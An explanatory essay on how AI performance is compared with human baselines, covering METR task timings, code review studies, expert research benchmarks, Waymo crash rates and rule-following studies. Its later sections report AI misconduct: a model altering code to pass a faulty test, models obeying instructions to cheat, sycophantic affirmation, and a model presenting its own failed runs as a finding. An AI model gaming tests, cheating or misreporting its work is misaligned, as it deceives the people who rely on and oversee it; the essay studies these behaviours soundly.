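The same experiment could yield a score of 400% or 50% of human performance, depending on the time allowed. The agents wrote and tested solutions more than ten times as fast as people, which gave them an early lead. People spent the first hours getting to know the problem and then gained more from each extra hour than the agents did.

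The 32 hours cover several attempts, and only the best one counts. Each human attempt lasted eight hours, so the human score in the last row is the best of four. This score measures what a small group of experts can achieve working separately. One expert working for 32 hours might do better or worse.

Agents have improved a great deal since then. For its time horizons, METR counts a RE-Bench attempt as a success if it reaches the average score of people who worked for about eight hours. In early 2026 it compared two Claude models on the four RE-Bench problems that the older one did not always solve:

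| Problem | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Turn a small language model into a chatbot | 0% | 100% |
| Get a weak model to solve programming contests | 25% | 100% |
| Predict the best way to spend a training budget | 25% | 86% |
| Repair a damaged language model | 50% | 100% |

Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the problems. Humans have therefore lost their narrow lead at eight hours, at least on these four problems. The 32-hour comparison is still unresolved, because the best of four experts is a higher standard than the average expert. The human scores also date from 2024, when the experts were allowed AI tools that are now badly outdated.

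### Above 16 hours

Leaving out the public tasks lowered METR's estimate of Opus 4.6's time horizon from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes, and nearly all of that difference came from RE-Bench. A handful of tasks can affect the estimate this much because METR has so few long ones. In January 2026, METR (2026) increased the number of tasks estimated to take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The enlarged suite has about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours.

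When an agent solves most of the longest tasks, the data no longer show where it would start to fail, so the horizon depends on the shape of the assumed curve. When METR changed Opus 4.6's record so that it passed every task under 15 minutes, its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered record was strictly better than the real one. The actual failures on very easy tasks had made the fitted curve shallower, so it dropped to 50% at a longer task length.

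*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the 95% interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon as 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the central figure literally, partly because researchers guessed the human times for many of the longest tasks. METR's *February 2026 progress report* describes the enlarged task suite as nearly saturated. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, along with a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

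On 20 November 2026, METR released new measurements that include tasks it estimates would take people far longer than the original ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites The Information in reporting that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take people about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

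Timing people on such tasks is expensive. At HCAST rates, one 40-hour attempt costs $2,000 to $4,000 before bonuses. If half the attempts fail after a full week's work, three successful timings of a single task cost $12,000 to $24,000. Estimates are much cheaper, but METR's earlier ones were often wrong by a factor of two or more. Over a large set of tasks, errors that differ from task to task partly cancel out, but errors that the estimators share, such as a habit of overestimating long projects, do not.

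The update also includes tasks that call for judgement, which are not measured in human working time. In one, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's staff rated the designs. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the staff considered none of them useful. In another task, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

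## Software and research work: passing tests or satisfying an expert

METR based its original time horizons on tasks that are scored automatically. For software tasks, this usually means running the new code against a set of tests. A project's maintainers also want code that is readable, documented and unlikely to cause trouble later, so they may reject a change that passes every test. An agent's human-relative score can therefore depend on whether tests or maintainers judge its work.

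### Code that passes the tests but needs more work

METR's *Research Update* (2025) describes a small study of the difference between passing tests and satisfying an expert. An agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The projects' developers had taken between 20 minutes and four hours on each task, with an average of 1.3 hours. METR scored the agent's code with the developers' tests, which the agent could not see, then read a sample of the submissions in full.

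The agent passed the tests 38% of the time, with a 95% interval of plus or minus 19 percentage points. METR's staff reviewed 15 submissions and found none that a project could merge into its code without substantial extra work. Of the four that had passed the tests, all lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and one had a fault in its core function that the developers' tests had missed.

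The agent had still done much of the job. METR estimated that a person would need about 26 minutes to fix a submission that had passed the tests, a third of the time the average task had taken. The sample of four submissions is also very small. Even if half of all such submissions were good enough to merge, a sample of four would have a 6% chance of containing none. METR's staff did not review any human code in the same way, so the study has no human baseline.

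### Maintainers review human and AI patches

METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports a larger study with a human baseline. The study uses SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software problems from 12 open-source projects. Four active maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 patches (proposed code changes) that five AI models had written for 95 of the problems. They also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had originally merged. The maintainers knew that some patches came from people, but not which ones.

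The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, although every one had passed review before. Many of the rejected patches seem to have been nearly acceptable, since the maintainers judged the average human patch to be 90% of the way to being mergeable. METR treats the 68% as the human baseline and divides each model's acceptance rate by it. When tests are the success criterion, the human baseline is 100%, because all the human patches pass them.

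METR found that the models' success rate was 34.9 percentage points lower with maintainers than with tests. After dividing by the human baselines, the gap was 24.2 points. Together, the two gaps imply these averages for the five models:

| Success criterion | Models | People | Human-relative score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing the tests | about 58% | 100% | 58% |
| Passing the tests and a maintainer's review | about 23% | 68% | 33% |

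The change of criterion also cut Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon on these problems from about 50 minutes to about 8.

METR's confidence intervals leave out the considerable uncertainty in the human baseline. With 47 patches, an acceptance rate of 68% has a 95% interval of roughly 55% to 81%. The models' score of 33% could therefore be from 28% to 41%, even if their own acceptance rate were exactly right.

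The human baseline is also demanding because it includes only patches that had succeeded. Developers usually revise a patch after reviewers comment on it, and abandoned patches never enter the benchmark. The models had one attempt and no feedback. Developers' first drafts would probably score below 68%, and using them as the baseline would raise the models' human-relative scores. On the other hand, METR asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, and in the 2025 study every submission that had passed the tests had that fault.

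METR does not conclude that agents are incapable of writing mergeable code, since better instructions might fix many of the problems. The newest model in the study dates from September 2025, and later models may do better. Also, not every project needs to meet a maintainer's standards. Passing the tests may be enough for a script that someone will run once and delete.

### Beating a colleague or meeting a standard

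Many kinds of professional work have no tests to run, so an expert has to judge the result. In OpenAI's GDPval, a benchmark introduced in 2025, experienced professionals compare two pieces of work made for the same assignment, one by a model and one by a human professional, without knowing which is which. The score is the share of comparisons that the model wins or ties. It is norm-referenced, because it depends on how good the human professional's work was.

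Epoch AI instead uses a criterion-referenced score. In October 2026, it gave six models 11 tasks based on its own work, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each task has a list of requirements that an employee's work would have to meet. The best two models met 65% of the requirements on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Epoch would consider a task safe to automate only if a model met all of its requirements.

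In a second round in November, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. On one task, analysing a data centre, two Claude models reached the lower level of a contractor.

An agent can win most of its comparisons with a colleague and still never meet a fixed standard. Suppose a report must meet ten requirements to be acceptable. The agent's reports always meet eight. A colleague's reports meet all ten 40% of the time and only six the rest of the time. A judge who counts requirements will prefer the agent's report in 60% of comparisons, but only the colleague ever produces an acceptable one. Conversely, if both always do acceptable work and the colleague's is always slightly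 better, the agent loses every comparison even though an employer could use everything it produces.

Judges comparing two pieces of work can also miss errors they have no reason to look for. In one of Epoch's October tasks, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but gave them too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A judge choosing between two well-written reports might not notice this mistake without checking the experiment's setup.

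A model can likewise have a high average on Epoch's scale while finishing very few tasks. If a task has ten requirements and a model has an independent 82% chance of meeting each, it meets all ten only 14% of the time. Hong and colleagues also warn that a score of 65% does not mean models are 65% of the way to automating the work, because they may be meeting the easier requirements.

Epoch's result has two qualifications. First, Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task before publishing the October results because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on its first try. Removing tasks that models can do makes it more likely that models will fail all the remaining ones. SuperGLUE's designers similarly widened the human lead by dropping tasks on which BERT did well. Second, the employee standard is an expectation that employees themselves may not always meet on a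 first draft. METR's maintainers rejected about a third of the human patches. A model's average of 82% may therefore be closer to the score of a typical employee's first draft than to 100%.

### TasteVal: well-prepared experts with an AI coder

The people who set a human baseline may have had help, which affects what the baseline means. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures how well people and models design experiments and interpret the results, using eight research problems in AI. The person or model under test describes each experiment in words, and a separate AI agent, running on Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs the experiment and reports back. Each person or model has 40 hours of computing time on a single processor.

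Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, NVIDIA and the University of Oxford. Before starting, each expert spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading about the relevant field and writing a short review of it. The experts used the same AI coder as the models but could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts attempted each problem, and the best attempt became the human baseline.

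Jaffe and Sherburn report two ratios. One divides the computing time that the expert baseline needed to reach a given score by the time the model needed. The other is a floor-adjusted ratio of final scores, with a weak sample solution at 0 and the best expert at 1. The brackets show 95% intervals:

| Model | Ratio of computing times | Ratio of final scores |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 (1.15–4.37) | 1.14 (1.01–1.31) |
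| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 (0.75–3.70) | 1.09 (0.91–1.29) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 (0.77–3.02) | 1.13 (0.94–1.32) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 (0.45–1.78) | 1.01 (0.80–1.37) |

Opus 5.5 therefore scores either 230% or 114% of the expert level on the same runs. The 230% figure matters if computing time limits research, and the 114% figure if the quality of the final result matters most.

The human baseline is hard to beat because it uses the best attempt at each problem. With 24 experts and eight problems, that is the best of three attempts on average, whereas each model's score averages six runs. Opus 5.5 would probably have a larger lead over the average expert. Each of its runs cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert, including wages and computing.

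However, the problems came with a clear measure of success, which real research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule on four problems, Claude Opus 5.0's ratio of computing times fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though with so few problems the drop was not statistically significant. The experts had the scoring rule for every problem, and the model's ratio would probably be higher if they had also worked without it.

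### AppSci-Bench: people and agents using the same model

*AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) gave people much more help. Each of its seven tasks is to build an AI agent for a business, such as one that checks supplier invoices for errors. The builder has to question a simulated customer, who gives details only when asked. Two people attempted each task, with a soft limit of four hours, and could use Claude Code with Opus 4.8 throughout. The study compared these people's results with those of Opus 4.8 building alone.

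| Task | Two people, each with Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 alone |
|---|---|---|
| Checking invoices | 0.99, 0.99 | 0.72 |
| Summarising customer calls | 0.45, 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Reviewing documents for compliance | 0.43, 0.66 | 0.35 |
| Making slides | 0.43, 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Airline customer service | 0.56, 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Answering questions about sales data | 0.51, 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Banking customer service | 0.09, 0.21 | 0.09 |

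Averaged over the seven tasks, Opus 4.8 alone scored 93% as high as the people did. On average, it scored 81% as high as the better person on each task and 109% as high as the weaker one. These figures overstate the model's performance because they average three successful builds and leave out any that failed.

The people in the study used Opus 4.8, so the gap between their results and those of Opus 4.8 alone is a rough estimate of what a person adds to the model. People may have helped partly by asking more questions. They drew out 83% of the customer's requirements, compared with 59% for Opus 4.8 alone. But the estimate is very uncertain because only two people did each task, and the model working alone also used a different harness. The study didn't measure how well people would have done without AI.

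### When to let people use AI

If an employer's staff already use AI and the employer is considering letting an agent work alone, the right baseline is the score of people working with AI. Suppose employees score 50 without AI and 80 with it, while the agent scores 70. The agent's score is 140% of the unassisted baseline but 88% of the assisted one, so replacing the employees would lower the quality of the work. The assisted baseline needs to come from people using the tools the employees have now, because one measured with an older model may be too low.

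AI assistance does not always help, so researchers need to measure the baseline for AI-assisted humans instead of assuming it is higher than the unassisted one. METR found in early 2025 that open-source developers worked more slowly when they used AI.

An unaided baseline is better for testing whether a model has matched human ability. If people can consult the model under test, they can submit its answer, so the human baseline rises along with the model. A model far better than any unaided person could then score only about 100% of the human level. An unaided baseline also stays comparable over time because it doesn't change when the tools improve.

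TasteVal combines the two by allowing AI help only with coding, a skill it isn't trying to measure. That suits a comparison of research judgement, but it doesn't show whether Opus 5.5 would outperform experts who could also ask an AI which experiment to run next. A partial ban is also hard to enforce over long tasks. The experts in Jaffe and Sherburn's study worked a median of 67 hours per attempt, and if any of them asked a chatbot for ideas without reporting it, the baseline would be partly AI-assisted in research judgement too.

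## Driverless cars: crash rates set against human drivers

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities. By June 2026 its cars had covered 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Waymo reports that they had 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death.

These human-relative scores compare failures, since nearly every trip ends without a crash whoever is driving.

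### Building the human crash rate

The human baseline is the number of vehicles in crashes divided by the miles people drove. The vehicle count comes from police reports, and the mileage comes from government traffic estimates.

A driverless fleet's crash rate should be compared with the number of human-driven vehicles that crash per mile, not the number of crashes. If two people each drive 100 miles and then collide, there is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100. In 2022, American police recorded 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Using the 1.9 figure would make a driverless fleet look nearly 1.8 times as dangerous, relative to human drivers, as it is.

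Comparing driverless cars with human drivers also requires the same definition of a crash for both. Federal rules at first required operators of driverless cars to report any physical contact, while people seldom call the police about a scratched bumper. People also fail to report about 32% of injury crashes, so Waymo divides the police-reported rate for human drivers by 0.68, which raises it by 47%. Without that correction, Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%. Waymo makes no such correction for serious injuries or airbag deployments.

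Finally, the driving has to be similar. Waymo counts only passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, built separate baselines at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). They used whole urban areas and did not correct for unreported crashes. The table gives human-driven vehicles in injury crashes per million miles:

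| City | Waymo's baseline | Waymo's, without the correction | Teoh and colleagues' baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.95 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| Los Angeles | 2.49 | 1.69 | 1.73 |
| Austin | 3.25 | 2.21 | 1.42 |
| San Francisco | 6.71 | 4.56 | 1.27 |

Once the correction is removed, the baselines nearly agree in Phoenix and Los Angeles, but in San Francisco Waymo's is still 3.6 times the IIHS figure. The IIHS area includes Oakland and other surrounding places, whereas Waymo's weighting favours dense districts, which have more crashes. Many Californian crash records also lacked coordinates, so the IIHS researchers had to match them by place name. Waymo's baseline probably reflects the streets its taxis use more closely, but the choice of baseline has a large effect. In San Francisco, Waymo's cars had 90% fewer injury crashes than human drivers by the company's figures and 76% fewer by the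 IIHS ones.

### One comparison worked through

Teoh and colleagues started with 977 incidents that operators reported to the federal government between July 2021 and December 2024. They excluded incidents that happened off public roads or under manual control, and those that weren't real crashes, such as a parking-gate arm touching a car. For the remaining 736, they read the operator's description and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported the incident to police if the car had no expensive sensors or famous name. They marked 64 cases involving driverless Waymo cars "yes" or "maybe".

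Those cars had driven 49.957 million miles, and people had driven about 222 billion in the same places and years:

Waymo: 64 / 49.957 ≈ 1.28 per million miles

People: 901,525 / 221,992 ≈ 4.06 per million miles

The ratio is 0.32, or 68% fewer crashes. For counts of rare events, the standard error of the ratio's logarithm is about

√(1/64 + 1/901,525) ≈ 0.125

This gives a 95% interval of 0.25 to 0.40. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from Waymo's 64 crashes, so more data on human drivers would hardly narrow the interval.

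The definition of a crash matters far more than sampling error:

| Waymo incidents counted | Number | Per million miles | Ratio to the human rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All that remained after the exclusions | 372 | 7.45 | 1.83 |
| "Yes" and "maybe" | 64 | 1.28 | 0.32 |
| "Yes" only | 25 | 0.50 | 0.12 |

The first row is an unfair comparison because it compares Waymo's scrapes with crashes that people reported to police. Choosing between the other two ratios is a matter of judgement. As a check, Teoh and colleagues looked for signs of police involvement and found them in 68% of the "yes" cases, 42% of the "maybe" cases and 16% of the rest. They concluded that their count was, if anything, too high. But the last group is so large that, if these shares hold for Waymo, police were involved in about 83 of the 372 incidents, which would raise the ratio to 0.41. Police can attend without filing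 a crash report, so 0.32 is still a reasonable estimate.

Waymo's own figures cover five times as many miles and avoid minor crashes. Its published reductions imply these counts:

| Outcome | Crashes expected of people | Waymo's crashes | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |

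The intervals here treat the human crash rate as exact, so they leave out any error in the 32% correction. Waymo has no confidence interval for that correction.

### Average drivers or attentive ones

The human crash rate includes drivers who were drunk, tired, speeding or looking at a phone. Streetsblog USA's *report waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026) argues that beating this average is too easy. Teoh partly agrees about where the advantage comes from, telling Claims Journal that Waymo's cars don't get distracted or drunk and, as far as his team knows, don't speed.

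The average human driver is the right comparison for estimating how a city's crash total would change if Waymo's cars replaced typical driving. But a sober, careful person deciding whether to drive or take a Waymo needs a comparison with sober, careful drivers.

Waymo has a model of a sober, attentive driver, which it calls NIEON, for "non-impaired with eyes on the conflict". The company uses it to test how well its software avoids collisions, but says it cannot readily turn the model into a crash rate. Police may record that a driver in a crash was drunk, but nobody knows how many miles people drive while sober and attentive. The 68%, 82% and 95% reductions therefore have no equivalents measured against such a driver.

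Comparing Waymo with attentive drivers instead of average ones could shrink its lead. Suppose, hypothetically, that people are impaired or distracted for 10% of their miles, and that those miles produce half of their crashes. Attentive driving then has a crash rate 0.56 times the average, and the IIHS ratio rises from 0.32 to 0.57. Waymo would still have 43% fewer crashes than attentive drivers. Its lead would disappear only if the impaired or distracted miles produced more than 70% of the crashes.

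Simulation avoids the need for mileage, but replaying only crashes biases the comparison against human drivers. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and put its software in the place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the one who had to respond. The real drivers score zero on these cases because only crashes were selected. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) acknowledges that "drivers at their worst" would be too easy a comparison on their own, and proposes a "nominal safe driver" as the benchmark. Running a model of an attentive driver through the same crashes would show how many such a driver could have avoided.

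*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarizes a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. Waymo had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than drivers overall. Compared with drivers of the newest cars, which have more safety features, it had 86% and 90% fewer. By these figures, drivers of the newest cars had about 14% fewer property-damage claims and 20% fewer injury claims than drivers overall. Some of these drivers still drive drunk or look at their phones, so the study doesn't settle how Waymo compares with an attentive driver.

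Driverless cars can also be compared with professional drivers. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared early driverless services in San Francisco with human ride-hail drivers. Waymo had a lower crash rate than the human drivers over about a million miles, but its competitor Cruise had a significantly higher one. Waymo's good result is therefore not evidence that other companies' driverless cars are safe.

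### Objections and replies

Waymo produces the numbers, chooses the methods and has an interest in the result. It replies that its crash counts come from reports required by law, that its methods have passed peer review, and that anyone can download the data and redo the calculation. The IIHS study, by Teoh and Kidd, used a different baseline and found 81% fewer injury crashes, close to Waymo's 82%. But the study isn't wholly independent of Waymo, because Teoh and Kidd had earlier written a checklist for such studies with Waymo researchers, and both analyses rely on Waymo's own count of its miles.

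The IIHS team also had to rely on crash descriptions written by the operators. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) had a language model read descriptions from all driverless-car companies. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated car had hit the other vehicle, but the model recognized only seven of these from the text. Human readers may do better, but they rely on the same descriptions.

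**The figures include crashes regardless of fault.** Waymo counts every crash in which its car hit something or was hit, and says that fault is a legal matter. Teoh and colleagues judged that Waymo's car was, or may have been, the main contributor in only 10 of the 64 crashes. In two-vehicle rear-end crashes, it hit the car in front twice and was hit from behind 13 times. When both drivers are human, the two totals are equal, because each crash has one driver who hits the car in front and one who is hit from behind.

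Driverless cars seem to be hit from behind no more often per mile than human drivers, which is evidence against the suspicion that they brake oddly and cause others to run into them. Teoh and colleagues found a rate 40% lower, though the interval just includes no difference (0.35 to 1.03). In Waymo's newer data, there were 48% fewer injuries in rear-end crashes, compared with 96% fewer at intersections. Rear-end crashes now make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, probably because a car can do little about a driver who fails to stop behind it.

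A Waymo car can ask a remote human worker for information when it meets an unusual situation. Its crash rate therefore reflects the car and its support staff together, much as an agent's benchmark score reflects both the model and its harness. The rate is a fair measure of the taxi service's safety, but it would be misleading as a measure of the software alone or of a future service with fewer helpers per car.

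Driving conditions limit the comparison. None of the cities gets much snow, so the comparison doesn't cover driving in it. Waymo also can't match human driving by time of day, because human mileage comes as an annual average. In the IIHS data, 48% of Waymo's crashes were on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. Slow streets would make crashes milder. But 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers', so Waymo may do more of its driving at night, when crash rates are higher. Without mileage for each condition, nobody can work out the combined effect.

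**Many of the cars are empty.** In 31 of the 64 crashes, the Waymo had no one inside to be hurt. Jang measured the effect of empty cars in 167 of the more serious driverless crashes, from several companies. Someone was injured in 28% of them, compared with 66% of similar human crashes. When the driverless car had passengers, the figure was 44%, so empty cars explained about 42% of the gap. These figures measure how bad crashes are, not how often they happen. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes with airbag deployments showed the same 82% reduction as injury crashes. The best figure for a passenger may be airbag deployments in the Waymo itself, which were 95% less frequent than in human-driven cars.

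### Too few miles to compare deaths

*Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the American death rate at about 1.1 to 1.4 per 100 million miles since 2014. To compare fleets, we need the number of vehicles involved in fatal crashes, which is higher because one death can involve several vehicles. In the IIHS data, people had 4,895 such involvements:

4,895 / 221,992 million miles ≈ 2.2 per 100 million miles

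At that rate, human drivers would have had about 1.1 fatal involvements over the 50 million miles in the study. Waymo had none, but a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have had a 33% chance (e^(−1.1)) of also having none. That chance falls to 5% at about 136 million miles, when the expected number of fatal involvements reaches three.

Waymo has now driven twice that far, and human drivers would have been involved in about six fatal crashes over that distance. But a single-digit count is still hard to interpret. If a fleet had two fatal crashes instead of six, the 95% interval for its ratio to the human rate would run from 0.04 to 1.2, which includes 1, meaning equal rates. A fleet with exactly half the human rate would have to drive about 725 million miles, with about eight fatal crashes, before the interval excluded 1. The distance needed is probably longer, because the human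 rate includes driving on faster roads than Waymo mostly uses. Waymo accepts that it has not driven enough miles to compare fatal crashes separately, and it includes deaths in its figure for serious injuries.

### What software agents have no equivalent of

Waymo's miles come from real traffic and customers' trips, whereas benchmark designers choose the tasks for software agents. Mileage is essential because, as *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) explains, raw incident counts depend on how much and where people use a system as well as on how it behaves. Most other driverless-car companies publish little or no mileage data, so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates.

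The human baseline is also unusually good. It covers 222 billion miles driven by people whose own safety was at stake, so it avoids the doubts about pay, motivation and giving up early that affect METR's and OSWorld's human results. Police reports distinguish vehicle damage from injuries, whereas OSWorld's pass-or-fail scoring counts a misformatted heading and a deleted folder as the same failure. Waymo publishes its method and data, so outsiders can check its baseline against others, such as the one from IIHS.

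Human drivers have a serious-injury crash about once every five million miles, and a laboratory test with a few hundred attempts would probably miss a failure that rare. AI developers could count the tasks their agents do for customers and sort the resulting incidents by severity. But they would have no human rate to compare against, because offices have no equivalent of police crash records to show how often employees delete the wrong file or email a password to a stranger.

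## Rule-following and dangerous capabilities: human comparisons in safety evaluations

Some safety claims compare an agent's conduct with people's, such as the claim that it breaks workplace rules no more often than an employee would. Others compare dangerous capabilities, such as the claim that a model is still worse than experts at biology or hacking. Office work has no records of rule-breaking comparable to police records of car crashes, so researchers usually put people in invented situations and record what they choose.

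### Workplace rules in GAIN

*GAIN* (Kawarada, Watanabe and Murakami, 2026) presents 1,200 scenarios in which a company rule conflicts with a business goal. In one, the company refuses to build custom features, but a large customer will cancel its subscription unless it gets one. The respondent can comply with the rule, deviate from it or escalate the decision to a superior. The set consists of 200 basic scenarios from hiring, customer support, advertising and finance, plus five versions of each that add a reason to break the rule, such as an executive who privately authorises an exception or a bonus for keeping the customer.

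Seven crowd workers judged each scenario, for a total of 8,400 decisions. They had to be at least 23 and have work experience, and they read the same instructions as the models. As an attention check, some dummy scenarios told workers which answer to choose. Kawarada and colleagues discarded every answer from workers who chose differently.

Without an added reason to break the rule, people complied 71.8% of the time and deviated 10.9%. GPT-5, GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss complied about as often as people. Gemma 3, Qwen-3 and Phi-4 deviated in 68 to 76% of cases, six or seven times the human rate. GPT-4.1-mini escalated 79.8% of its decisions.

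When people had an added reason to break a rule, their compliance fell to between 42% and 52%. They broke rules most often (33.4% of the time) when a superior or colleague encouraged it, and 20.1% of the time when they stood to gain personally. GPT-5, GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss broke rules for personal gain only 0.6 to 4.0% of the time. Under pressure, GPT-5 escalated more than half of its decisions.

The human baseline for rule-breaking therefore depends on the pressure people are under. An agent that breaks rules 15% of the time does so 1.4 times as often as people under no pressure, but less than half as often as people whose boss encourages it.

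The workers hardly agreed with one another, scoring 0.11 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kawarada and colleagues take this as a sign that the scenarios are real dilemmas with no single right answer. Hurried clicking would also lower agreement, and the attention checks catch only people who fail to read an explicit instruction. But the answers changed a good deal with the type of pressure, so many workers must have been reading the scenarios.

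Because there is no answer key, the main score measures how closely a model's mix of choices resembles the human mix, with 1 meaning identical. A model that breaks rules more often can therefore score higher. Suppose people comply 50% of the time, deviate 20% and escalate 30%. A model that never deviates scores 0.89, while one that deviates half the time scores 0.93, if both split their remaining choices between complying and escalating in the same proportion as people. Readers need the deviation rates themselves to check a claim that an agent breaks rules no more often than people.

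Even those rates measure good conduct only roughly, because Kawarada and colleagues deliberately made the rules imperfect. They think an experienced employee would sometimes make an exception, such as replacing a new product that a disappointed customer accidentally damaged.

### Whether people do what they say

Nothing happened to GAIN's workers whatever they chose. Kawarada and colleagues acknowledge that specialists facing real consequences might decide differently.

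People can be badly wrong about their own conduct. In an obedience experiment, 149 participants received an unethical request from the experimenter; 77% complied, 14% refused and 9% reported it to an ethics committee. When researchers asked a separate group of 138 people what they would do, only 4% expected to comply. A baseline built from those predictions would have put human compliance at about a twentieth of its actual rate. An agent that complied 20% of the time would then have seemed to comply five times as often as people, when it actually complied about a quarter as often.

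Models show a similar gap. Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, first asked seven models to choose between an honest option and a shortcut in workplace dilemmas, such as marking a failing test as skipped. GPT-5.6 Sol chose the shortcut in none of 200 dilemmas. It then worked on small programming tasks in which one of five tests contradicted the written specification, so no correct program could pass them all. In 103 of 120 attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol changed its program to pass the faulty test. Two Claude models never did so in 240 attempts and reported the problem in 238 of them.

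The two parts of the study used different tasks, and the instructions for the programming part were ambiguous. They told the agent to follow the specification but also said the team would accept the work when all the tests passed. When Ozer and Nti added a sentence saying the specification took priority, none of the seven models cheated in 280 attempts. A human programmer might also have been unsure which instruction mattered more. The study tested no programmers, so GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating rate of 86% has no human baseline.

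### Cheating for real money

*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) compared how people and language models responded to the same requests to cheat. In the first task, a die appears on the screen ten times and each reported point earns one cent, so reporting a six every time pays the most. First, 390 people wrote instructions for someone else to do the reporting. These instructions then went to several language models and to another 975 people, who were offered money to follow them. In the second task, 869 people and the models declared earnings subject to a 35% tax that went to the Red Cross.

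When told to cheat as much as possible, people complied about 25 to 40% of the time. The models complied about 60% of the time in the tax task and 95% in the die task. Both people and models nearly always followed instructions to be honest.

This is much better evidence about behavior than GAIN's hypothetical choices, because people acted for real money and everyone received the same requests. However, the sums were tiny, and the models date from 2023 and 2024. In the 2026 programming results, the two Claude models never cheated, while Gemini 3.6 Flash cheated in all 120 attempts, so no single rate describes current models.

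The human cheating rate also varies greatly. When people in Köbis and colleagues' study reported their own die rolls, about 95% were honest. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) cites cheating rates of about 50% across common laboratory tasks. An agent that cheats 25% of the time therefore cheats five times as often as people by the first figure and half as often by the second. For an agent that acts on other people's instructions, the closest human baseline is the 25 to 40% of people who cheated when told to.

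Some studies compare how models and people give ordinary advice. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that 11 models affirmed users' actions 50% more than people did, even when the users mentioned manipulation or deception. The ratio alone does not show how often the models or the people affirmed those actions.

Online workers can now have an AI agent fill in a survey, which makes human baselines collected from them less reliable. *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate* (2026) tested detection checks on 3,242 people and on 360 runs by nine agents. Most current models would easily pass an attention check like GAIN's, which tells the respondent which button to press. If many workers delegated their answers to agents, the "human" baseline would move towards the models' behaviour, and models would appear more similar to humans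 than they are.

### Expert baselines for dangerous capabilities

AI developers also use human ability as a threshold when judging how dangerous a model is. According to *STREAM (ChemBio)*, Anthropic and OpenAI both regard a system that could automate a junior AI researcher's work as high risk. Both also look for models that could help a malicious novice develop biological or chemical weapons. Yet developers have sometimes omitted a human comparison from their reports where one was highly relevant, or described a model as "above human average" without defining the expertise of the people in the average.

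METR's human timings, which cover cybersecurity as well as software, are a well-documented expert baseline. The published details include the participants' experience, working conditions and pay. Readers can see from these details, for example, that bonuses may have led participants to abandon hard tasks, which would make the experts look weaker than they are.

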